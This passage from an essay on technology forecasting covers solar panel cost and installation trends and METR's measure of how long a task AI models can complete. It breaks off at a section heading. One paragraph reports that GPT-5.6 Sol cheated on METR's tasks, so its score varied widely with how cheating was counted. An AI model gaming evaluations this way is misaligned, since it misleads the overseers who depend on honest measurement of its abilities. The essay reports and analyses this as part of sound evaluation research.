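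He sees two contradictions in this forecast of flat annual installations. First, installations had been growing for a decade under existing policies, so the growth should have continued if those policies stayed in place. Second, panels were getting 20% to 25% cheaper with each doubling of total production. The world had about 500 GW of solar at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would bring that to 2,500 GW, which is 2.3 doublings and would make panels 40% to 49% cheaper. It would be odd if such a large price drop did not increase annual demand.

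Koomey suspected that the model also had built-in limits on how much solar a power grid could take, like those he had once found for wind in a US government model. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, describe similar limits in the large models that climate researchers use, including floor costs, levels below which a technology's modelled cost can never fall. Modellers added limits because a model with perfect foresight of falling costs would otherwise build solar faster than is physically possible. But actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors.

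The IEA replies to its critics that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main one shows where governments' stated policies would lead, and governments can change their policies. This is a reasonable defence for not predicting new subsidies, but it doesn't explain why growth should stop when policies stay the same, or why the net-zero scenario, which didn't depend on stated policies, was also too low. BloombergNEF and Wood Mackenzie, which do sell forecasts, made the same mistake.

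### The first fall

Astral Codex Ten uses the IEA's projections as an example of people expecting a curve to bend too soon, but wrongly claims that solar deployment has grown at the same rate every year. Yearly installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*.

Solar installations are falling in 2026. pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF had expected 753 GW for the year in early 2025 and 649 GW in December 2025. By the end of November 2026 it had cut its forecast to 556 GW, 15% less than the world installed in 2025, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). After nearly two decades of forecasts that were too low, BloombergNEF's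 analysts wrote, "2026 is the year when the forecasts turn out to have been too optimistic."

Most of the fall is in China, which installed more than half of the world's new solar in 2025. That June, the government replaced guaranteed prices for new solar and wind power with competitive auctions. In provinces with a lot of solar, electricity is now so cheap at midday that many projects are no longer profitable. Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026) reports that new Chinese installations fell by 55% in the first nine months of 2026, although they are being compared with a period when developers were rushing to finish before the rules changed. SolarPower Europe calls the global decline the first in over 20 years, but the analytics firm GlobalData counts an earlier one in 2018, according to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline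 in eight years* (2026).

The world added about 50 GW of solar capacity in 2015 and 655 GW in 2025, which is growth of 29% a year. Continuing at that rate would bring about 850 GW in 2026, half as much again as BloombergNEF now expects. For that one year, a forecast of no growth would be closer to BloombergNEF's figure.

The IEA's latest forecast again shows annual solar additions staying flat. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports a total of 3,600 GW for 2026 to 2031, or about 600 GW a year. This is a forecast, not a policy scenario, and it may well be closer than its predecessors. But anyone who projects a plateau every year will eventually be right, so one success would be little evidence that the method works. SolarPower Europe expects annual additions to start growing again in 2027 and reach 864 GW in 2030. Even that is below the 1,000 GW a year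 that the LUT researchers expected by 2030 at the latest.

### Two laws for falling costs

The trend in cost has been steadier than the trend in installations, and statisticians have studied it more closely. They mostly use two formulas. One applies the idea behind Moore's law in chips to the cost of any technology and makes cost an exponential trend in time:

cost = p₀ · e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. For solar panels μ is about −0.10.

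Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, ties cost to x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = B · x^(−w)

B and w are constants. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Engineers often call this an experience curve, and *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) mentions that the price of Ford's Model T followed one quite well. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

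Wright's law and Moore's law give the same answer if production grows exponentially. If the total ever made grows as e^(gt), Wright's law gives a cost that falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with μ = −wg. For example, if production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 7% a year under either law.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production slows, as it now has. The world passed 3,000 GW of installed solar in early 2026. If it adds another 3,600 GW by the end of 2031, as the IEA expects, total production will double only a little more than once in that time. Wright's law then implies that panel prices will fall by about a quarter over those six years, while Moore's law at the old rate implies they will fall by almost half. The slowdown may finally show which law predicts solar prices better.

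### Testing the laws on the past

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well such formulas predict, using cost and production records for 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer. The records covered 10 to 39 years. The researchers ran hindcasts, fitting each formula to the data up to a past date and comparing its predictions with what came next.

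The researchers tested six formulas. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on annual production instead of total production to date did worse at short horizons. Another, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted past data well, but its predictions were so erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. A formula with more adjustable parameters can fit random variation in past data more closely and still predict poorly.

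The two laws' similar scores don't show that both describe the cause correctly. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every record, and the laws coincide when production grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law had only a slight advantage, and that when one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction.

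Bill Gates had said that exponential improvement is rare and that people wrongly expected it because of computers. Nagy and colleagues disagreed, because the other technologies in their data also improved exponentially, only more slowly than computers. However, their sample is biased toward that conclusion because it contains few technologies that failed.

Using data up to 2009 and Moore's law, they also projected that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. They added that large solar plants cost about two-thirds as much, which implies 4 cents and a range of 2 to 8. Electricity from large plants that opened in 2020 averaged close to 6 cents worldwide, so the projection was somewhat too optimistic, but the result was well within the range.

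### How wide the range should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how the error of a cost forecast grows with its horizon. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n. The shocks average zero and have a typical size σ (the standard deviation). A shock has a lasting effect because next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended. Nagy and colleagues had instead drawn a line through the whole record, as if costs would soon return to it. Solar costs had risen just before their forecast began, so the forecast started with a sudden drop down to the line.

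To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start at the latest cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate over τ years, which contributes σ²τ to the variance, the average squared error. And the forecaster knows the drift only from m past changes, so the estimate has a variance of σ²/m. The forecaster multiplies this estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Together these give

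variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when a panel cost $0.82 per watt. The middle forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or 15 cents per watt. The bracket in the formula is 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8, and multiplying it by 0.15² gives a variance of 0.58, so the standard deviation is 0.76. The actual price should fall within two standard deviations of the middle forecast about 95% of the time. Because these are logarithms, the range comes from dividing and multiplying 15 cents by e^(1.52), or 4.6, which gives 3.3 to 69 cents per watt.

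The same calculation for other horizons, in 2013 money:

| Years ahead | New shocks (τ) | Uncertain drift (τ²/m) | Middle forecast | Range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 50 cents | 24 to 102 cents | 4 |
| 17 | 17 | 8.8 | 15 cents | 3.3 to 69 cents | 21 |
| 33 | 33 | 33 | 3 cents | 0.26 to 35 cents | 130 |
| 66 | 66 | 132 | 0.11 cents | 0.0016 to 7.6 cents | 4,600 |

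When the forecast horizon reaches 33 years, the length of the record, the two sources of error are the same size. Beyond that, most of the uncertainty is about the trend itself, and at 66 years the forecast is almost useless as a guide to the price. With a shorter record, uncertainty about the trend becomes the larger source of error sooner. With only five years of data, the 17-year forecast would be uncertain by a factor of at least 13 in each direction instead of 4.6.

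Even these ranges are too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with more than 6,000 hindcasts, each using only six years of cost data to predict costs up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. One likely reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the following year, the predicted errors matched the actual ones. For solar, this adjustment raises the estimated chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 from about 1% to about 5%.

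The forecast can be checked as far as 2026. For that year, the middle forecast is 22 cents per watt in 2013 money, with a range from 6 to 80 cents by the plain formula. Joule Post reports that a common type of panel averaged €0.114 per watt in Europe in September 2026, which is a little under 10 cents after converting the currency and adjusting for inflation. The trend was therefore too cautious, since the price was less than half the middle forecast, though still within the range.

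Some of that gap probably won't last. According to Infobae, the IEA estimates that over 90% of Chinese solar component makers are losing money and that more than 70 companies have gone bankrupt since 2024. Panels are selling for less than they cost to make, so the current price overstates how far technology has cut costs. In the United States, where trade barriers keep out the cheapest panels, the median price in October was 38.5 cents, or about 27 cents in 2013 money, which is slightly above the middle forecast.

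### Forecasts for the whole energy system

Way and colleagues applied Wright's law, with error ranges of this kind, to solar, wind, batteries and electrolyzers (machines that make hydrogen from water). They also compared past solar costs with 2,905 projections from nine teams that build the climate models described earlier. On average, those teams projected that the cost of solar systems would fall 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall of even 6% a year. Costs actually fell 15% a year, which adds up to 80% over the decade, compared with 23% under the average projection. A forecast for 2020 that other researchers made in 2010 by extending Wright's law was far closer than any of the models.

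In hindcasts, most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the forecasts' 95% range. The forecasts did less well for electrolyzers because their record was short and erratic. But these tests used the amounts that companies actually built later, which a real forecaster wouldn't have known. They show that cost can be estimated fairly well from production, but they don't test how well anyone can forecast production.

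The method also did not always beat people, as the comparison with climate models might imply. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* summarizes a 2021 comparison of expert estimates and trend formulas for six energy technologies, in which all the methods predicted that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

Way and colleagues concluded that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save the world trillions of dollars, even without counting the climate benefits. An earlier version of the paper (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) found that a slower transition, defined as one in which clean energy grew more slowly than it was growing then, would be more expensive. By that definition, solar has since moved toward the slower path. Its output had grown by an average of 44% a year for three decades, but grew by about 29% a year from 2022 to 2025, to 2,778 terawatt-hours.

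This doesn't refute their cost forecasts, because under Wright's law costs fall more slowly when companies build less. Four years is also a short time for projections that run for decades, and the current glut of panels makes recent prices hard to interpret. The claim about savings may never be fully testable, since it compares two futures, only one of which will happen.

### Why the method suited solar panels

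Cost per watt is close to what most users of these forecasts want to know. Someone comparing solar with coal needs the cost of solar electricity, and the price of a panel is a large part of that cost. Moravec and Kurzweil forecast intelligence from computing power, a much more distant proxy.

Panel prices are still an imperfect guide to the cost of solar electricity. Joule Post puts the cost of a large American solar farm at $0.80 to $1.60 per watt, so panels at 38.5 cents make up between a quarter and a half of it. The rest covers costs such as land, frames, wiring and labor, and Farmer and Lafond note that these costs have fallen more slowly. Cost is also only a proxy for how much solar people will install. A perfect forecast of panel prices would have missed the 2026 decline in installations, because panels were cheaper than ever when Chinese developers stopped building.

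Solar panels also suit extrapolation because factories make so many of them. More than a billion were installed in 2025, assuming around 550 watts each. A manufacturer can change one step of the process, see the result within weeks and apply it to millions of panels. The overall rate of progress doesn't depend much on any one of these small improvements, whereas Stine's speed curve depended on a new kind of vehicle every few decades.

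Unlike most popular forecasters of the 1990s, Farmer and Lafond also stated how wrong they might be, based on thousands of earlier errors. Their formula can be used without knowing how panels work, but it can still fail when a trend changes. Its error range allows for sudden breaks only to the extent that other technologies in the data had them, and a record of steady years can't be used to predict a limit like the one that stopped processor clock speeds from rising.

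### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Nuclear power shows that rapid growth doesn't guarantee falling costs. Way and colleagues write that nuclear energy grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind have in recent decades. Yet the cost of electricity from new American plants rose by a factor of two or three over the following decades, while a forecaster using Wright's law would have expected much cheaper reactors. Reactors are few, large and mostly built on site, so builders have fewer chances to learn by repetition. Stricter safety rules also raised costs. Unlike expert forecasts of solar costs, which were too high, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, according to a study cited by Farmer and Lafond.

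Nuclear power is one of many technologies that haven't become cheaper. After adjusting for inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, because better equipment has only made up for the exhaustion of the easiest deposits. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Way and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of technologies have shown no clear improvement in cost, and they apply Wright's law only to the few that have. Improvement rates tend to persist, so a long record of falling costs is good evidence that a technology belongs to that group. The formulas can't show whether a new technology without such a record belongs to it.

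The hindcasts make the method look somewhat better than it is, because of how researchers chose the technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs rose most steeply. They judged this from each technology's complete record, including years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. Of the remaining 53, 39 were chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data came from a 1972 book and so ends before the oil shocks of that decade.

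Technologies that failed early are missing from the dataset. Nagy and colleagues included every record they could find with at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data, and companies rarely keep making a product that long if it stays too expensive to sell.

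## The length of tasks AI systems can do

Solar panels have had a price per watt for decades, but AI long had no comparable measure of progress. Test scores can't rise above 100%, and researchers keep replacing the tests that models have mastered with harder ones. In March 2025 METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. This measure has no built-in ceiling. Several forecasts based on it in early 2026 proved too low within months. But the same models do much worse at real work than the measure suggests, so a forecaster could predict the trend correctly and still be wrong about its consequences.

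### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR combined three sets of tasks because no existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025 (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). The easiest set has 66 small steps of software work that each take a person up to 30 seconds. The other two contain longer problems in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, including research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. METR timed people with relevant expertise, then had the models attempt the same tasks.

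For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. This S-curve shows how success varies with task length rather than over the years, so its shape has no bearing on whether AI progress will level off.

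METR then plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date, on a logarithmic scale. In the first version, the points from 2019 to 2025 lay close to a straight line, with the time horizon doubling about every seven months. METR extrapolated this trend to project that, within five years, AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

### The choice of starting year

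METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for three periods. The table applies each one to Claude Opus 4.5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025. METR estimated its time horizon at 320 minutes.

| Models included | Doubling time | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
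| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

After two years, the slowest trend gives a task length of less than two working weeks, and the fastest gives most of a working year. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For the January version, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected or removed some of the old ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the models were the same. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. At that rate, Opus 4.5's estimate of 320 minutes would grow to 54 hours in a year instead of 93 hours.

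To choose between the periods, a forecaster needs a reason for the faster pace. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes it to heavy spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers began this spending in 2024 and could increase it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget, so the post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The date could be wrong, but the forecast is based on a reason for the pace to change.

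### What the next models did

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. In March, METR corrected its statistical assumptions, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction equals only about a month of progress at the fastest of the three rates.

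METR then evaluated Claude Mythos Preview that spring and estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". Four months after Opus 4.5, the slowest trend gives about 8 hours and the fastest about 14, so even the fastest was too low. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement online and METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who had joined METR conceded that predictions made a month earlier felt much too conservative. The old trend had implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

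In June the measure became almost unusable when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Extending the slowest trend to June gives 11 hours, and extending the fastest gives 28. So whether progress matched the slowest trend or far exceeded the fastest depends on whether cheating counts as failure or success.

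METR needs more tasks that the models can't do. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. METR also measures only some models, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes to limited capacity.

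*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update on November 20, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The same week, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduced an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, made by Benjamin Todd of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. If that refers to the usual 50% success rate, it is close to the middle row of the table a year after Opus 4.5. But Todd converted scores on other tests into hours, so his figure is itself a projection of how those scores relate to hours.

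### The Wharton curves

Between the January table and the Mythos result, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) that the same data fit a slowdown. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, plotted against release date. METR had considered such a curve and placed its midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper came out. Their curve typically missed the data by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential (average squared errors of 27 and 340).

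The S-curve's better fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Errors measured in minutes depend almost entirely on the latest models, because a curve can be wrong about GPT-2 by a factor of ten and miss by only a fraction of a minute. METR had fitted its exponential to logarithms, which give equal weight to equal ratios. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimizing the same error they then used to compare the two curves, and the S-curve had three adjustable parameters while the exponential had two. They admit that the comparison isn't fair.

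Measurements available when the curve was published also cast doubt on it. An S-curve reaches half its limit at its midpoint, which here was around June 2025. METR's estimates around then were close to 100 minutes (94 for a model from April and 109 for one from July), so the limit must have been roughly 200 minutes. METR had already put Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models used for the curve, at 289 minutes and then at 320. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 was wide enough to include 200 minutes, but the range for Opus 4.6 started at 300.

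Ge and colleagues also built a model with a mechanism in it. They treat a system's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b and r are S-curves over time for the basic model and for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fit, the basic-model curve reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens, unless somebody invents a third technology of similar importance.

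Kurzweil also described progress as a series of S-curves, but he assumed that the next method would arrive on time, while Ge and colleagues assume that it won't. The data on the first two technologies can't show which assumption is right. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field and present their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast.

Astral Codex Ten gives the paper first place in a "hall of fame" of premature S-curves, because the next model released was well above the curve. That criticism is fair for the simple S-curve. The two-technology model gave nearly the same projections as METR's exponential until July, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview exceeded both. Only the two-technology model predicted that growth would flatten after July, and it is hard to tell whether that happened from a measurement that could be anywhere between 11 and 270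 hours. The data up to 2025 contained very little information about the limit, which is a problem for any S-curve fitted early.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten uses two geysers to illustrate his rule that an unexplained trend should last about as long again as it already has. Someone who knows only that one geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago should expect the second to erupt much sooner.

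Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives another seven years, and puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%. The figure follows from a simple formula. If a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is

t / (t + x)

With t = 7 and x = 2, this is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves 22%. The seven years are a median, so the trend is as likely as not to outlast them.

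The result depends heavily on the starting date. Under Alexander's own wording, the count starts when the trend last changed shape. If the doubling time fell from about 200 days to 89 in 2024, then by early 2026 the current trend was two years old, and the chance that it would end within two more years was 50%. A forecaster who counts from 2024 is predicting a particular speed of improvement, which accounts for the difference between 19 and 93 hours, while one who counts from 2019 is predicting only that AI will keep improving somehow.

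The rule also assumes that people come across a trend at a random point in its life, but hardly anyone graphs a trend until it has had a remarkable run. It further assumes complete ignorance of what drives the trend. By 2001, clock speeds had been rising for 30 years, so the rule implied a 12% chance that they would stall within four years. Gelsinger at Intel, who knew how much heat the chips produced, had good reason to put the chance much higher. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than relying on the rule. His argument is aimed at people who call AI a mystery but are sure that it is about to level off, and it works against them.

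### What the minutes measure

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's problems but reject human completion time as a scale for them. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length, while the time to answer a question depends on the subject, the tools and the person's experience. Marcus and Davis don't believe a model's success rate tracks this mixture of factors. They think one could assemble a reasonable set of tasks on which GPT-4's success rate is 50% for those that take people 30 seconds, and another on which it is 50% for those that take 20 minutes. They ask where songwriting would go on the graph, given that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent years on one.

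METR's estimate of GPT-4's time horizon fell by more than half when it revised its test with new tasks. Time horizons calculated from WeirdML, a separate test, doubled about every five months but were almost four times as long as METR's. The length of a time horizon is therefore fairly arbitrary, while its growth rate is more consistent across tests.

Even the speed is open to question, because a doubling of task length may not reflect the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model can thus go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.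 The leading models crossed that easier range in 2024, which would make the trend since then look steeper.

The easy stretch can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, with a time horizon of 60 minutes. A year later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, a doubling about every 97 days. Even if its true figure was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's range, the doubling time would be about five months, still faster than the trend since 2019.

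*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises the same objection to all AI tests. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If so, nobody can tell from scores alone whether progress is speeding up.

Marcus's other main objection is to the 50% bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responded to the Mythos result by pointing out that a model which fails half the time is unreliable, and that there was no data for 95% or 99% success. METR does publish time horizons for 80%, and Naam gives about four hours for Mythos Preview. A 50% figure of 16 hours and an 80% figure of 4 hours fit METR's formula with β = 1, and the same curve can be extended to stricter standards:

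| Required success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 95% | about 50 minutes |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and the times in them would be shorter if the model's 50% figure is above 16 hours. They show how much Marcus's point matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, but it matters less for the trend. Witkin, who harshly criticizes METR in *Against the METR graph*, notes that the 80% figures have grown at a similar rate to the 50% ones. If that continues and task lengths double every four months, models will reach a given task length at 80% eight months after they reach it at 50%.

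Marcus concludes that the graph is no basis for predictions about future AI. This is too strong for the kind of task METR measures, because people who extended the line in 2025 made better forecasts than those who expected it to bend. But he has a good case for other kinds of work, since all the tasks in the graph he criticized were related to software, and a proxy is trustworthy only over the range where someone has checked it against what it is meant to measure.

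### Abilities missing from the list

Trend lines also cover only abilities that someone was already measuring. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a table from a 2016 Harvard Business Review article in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do at the time. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which by 2025 were the abilities people cared about most. Extending every trend in the table perfectly would have predicted improvements in the abilities Ng listed, but not the arrival of these others.

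Second Thoughts has a similar example. A forecaster in 2013 could have projected speech-recognition scores for 2015 quite well, but could not have predicted from those scores that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

Erdil finds the same error in several well-known forecasts. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come toward human ability in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, just as neural networks were making that unnecessary. Erdil's most recent example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work already exposed to AI by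 the fraction of it worth automating and by the savings per task. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for better versions of the language models of 2024 but far too low for whatever exists in 2034, though it is too early to check this.

He still considers extrapolation the more reliable method for abilities that models already have to some degree, which is how METR uses it. For abilities they lack, he would start from the human brain. He assumes that discovering a learning method as good as the brain's takes an amount of computing between what researchers have already used, up to 10³⁰ calculations, and 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. He treats every power of ten in that range as equally likely, so a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the 15 powers and gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

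This calculation is at least as fragile as a trend line. Lowering the ceiling from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ changes the chance before halving to 30%. Like Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates, it also relies on one total for the whole brain, which can't be used to predict when a particular ability will arrive. Erdil does expect AI to catch up first where it has plenty of data and where evolution gave people no special talent, which puts scientific reasoning ahead of handling objects.

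### From tests to work

Experts have also recently underestimated AI systems' test scores. A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected a score of 14% on a coding benchmark, but a model scored 33%.

A forecaster who predicts such scores correctly still has to work out what they mean for a workplace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can use reinforcement learning in both fields because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a computer scores the result, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have consequences. He adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

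AI companies have begun to publish internal figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend. But their success rate falls below half at two to four hours, compared with 16 or more in METR's measurements. It also varies with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

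At a stricter standard of 80% success, Naam finds that AI handles tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly 6 and 9 hours. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because a specialist who knows the work is faster than the generally skilled programmers it timed. If the length of tasks AI can do at work doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of 20 months. Naam argues that this length is growing much more slowly at 80% success, so the gap is widening.

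OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful anyway. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. In a survey, the median researcher said that keeping the best coding agents for three months was worth 30% of the team's computing power. An assistant that fails half the time can be valuable if someone can check its work quickly, but an automated researcher would have to work without that checking.

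METR has tested directly whether AI models can speed up a real research project. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and over 82 records they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% costs roughly $2,500 of human work, though METR calls this figure very uncertain. Most of the human time had gone into ideas that failed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, which people would have achieved for less than $4,000. Two older models' apparent gains were random noise.

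METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found clearly useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

Yet models may already be speeding up the trend. On November 5 METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, summarized in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). On the company's own index of test scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. This would be the loop Kurzweil described, in which better computers help to design their successors, and a forecaster who extended the earlier rate would have missed half of the year's progress. Naam replies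 that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites economists who trace much of the acceleration to higher spending. METR also redacted some of its evidence at Anthropic's insistence. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is several times the measured gain in the pace of progress.

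## How accurate technology forecasts are across many cases

Single cases can support almost any view of extrapolation, because people can choose examples that favor it, such as solar panel prices, or examples that count against it, such as processor clock speeds. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few chosen examples. A few researchers have instead collected dozens or hundreds of old forecasts and scored them all. The share of long-range technology forecasts they count as correct ranges from 14% to 76% or more, partly because they define "correct" differently.

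### What counts as a hit

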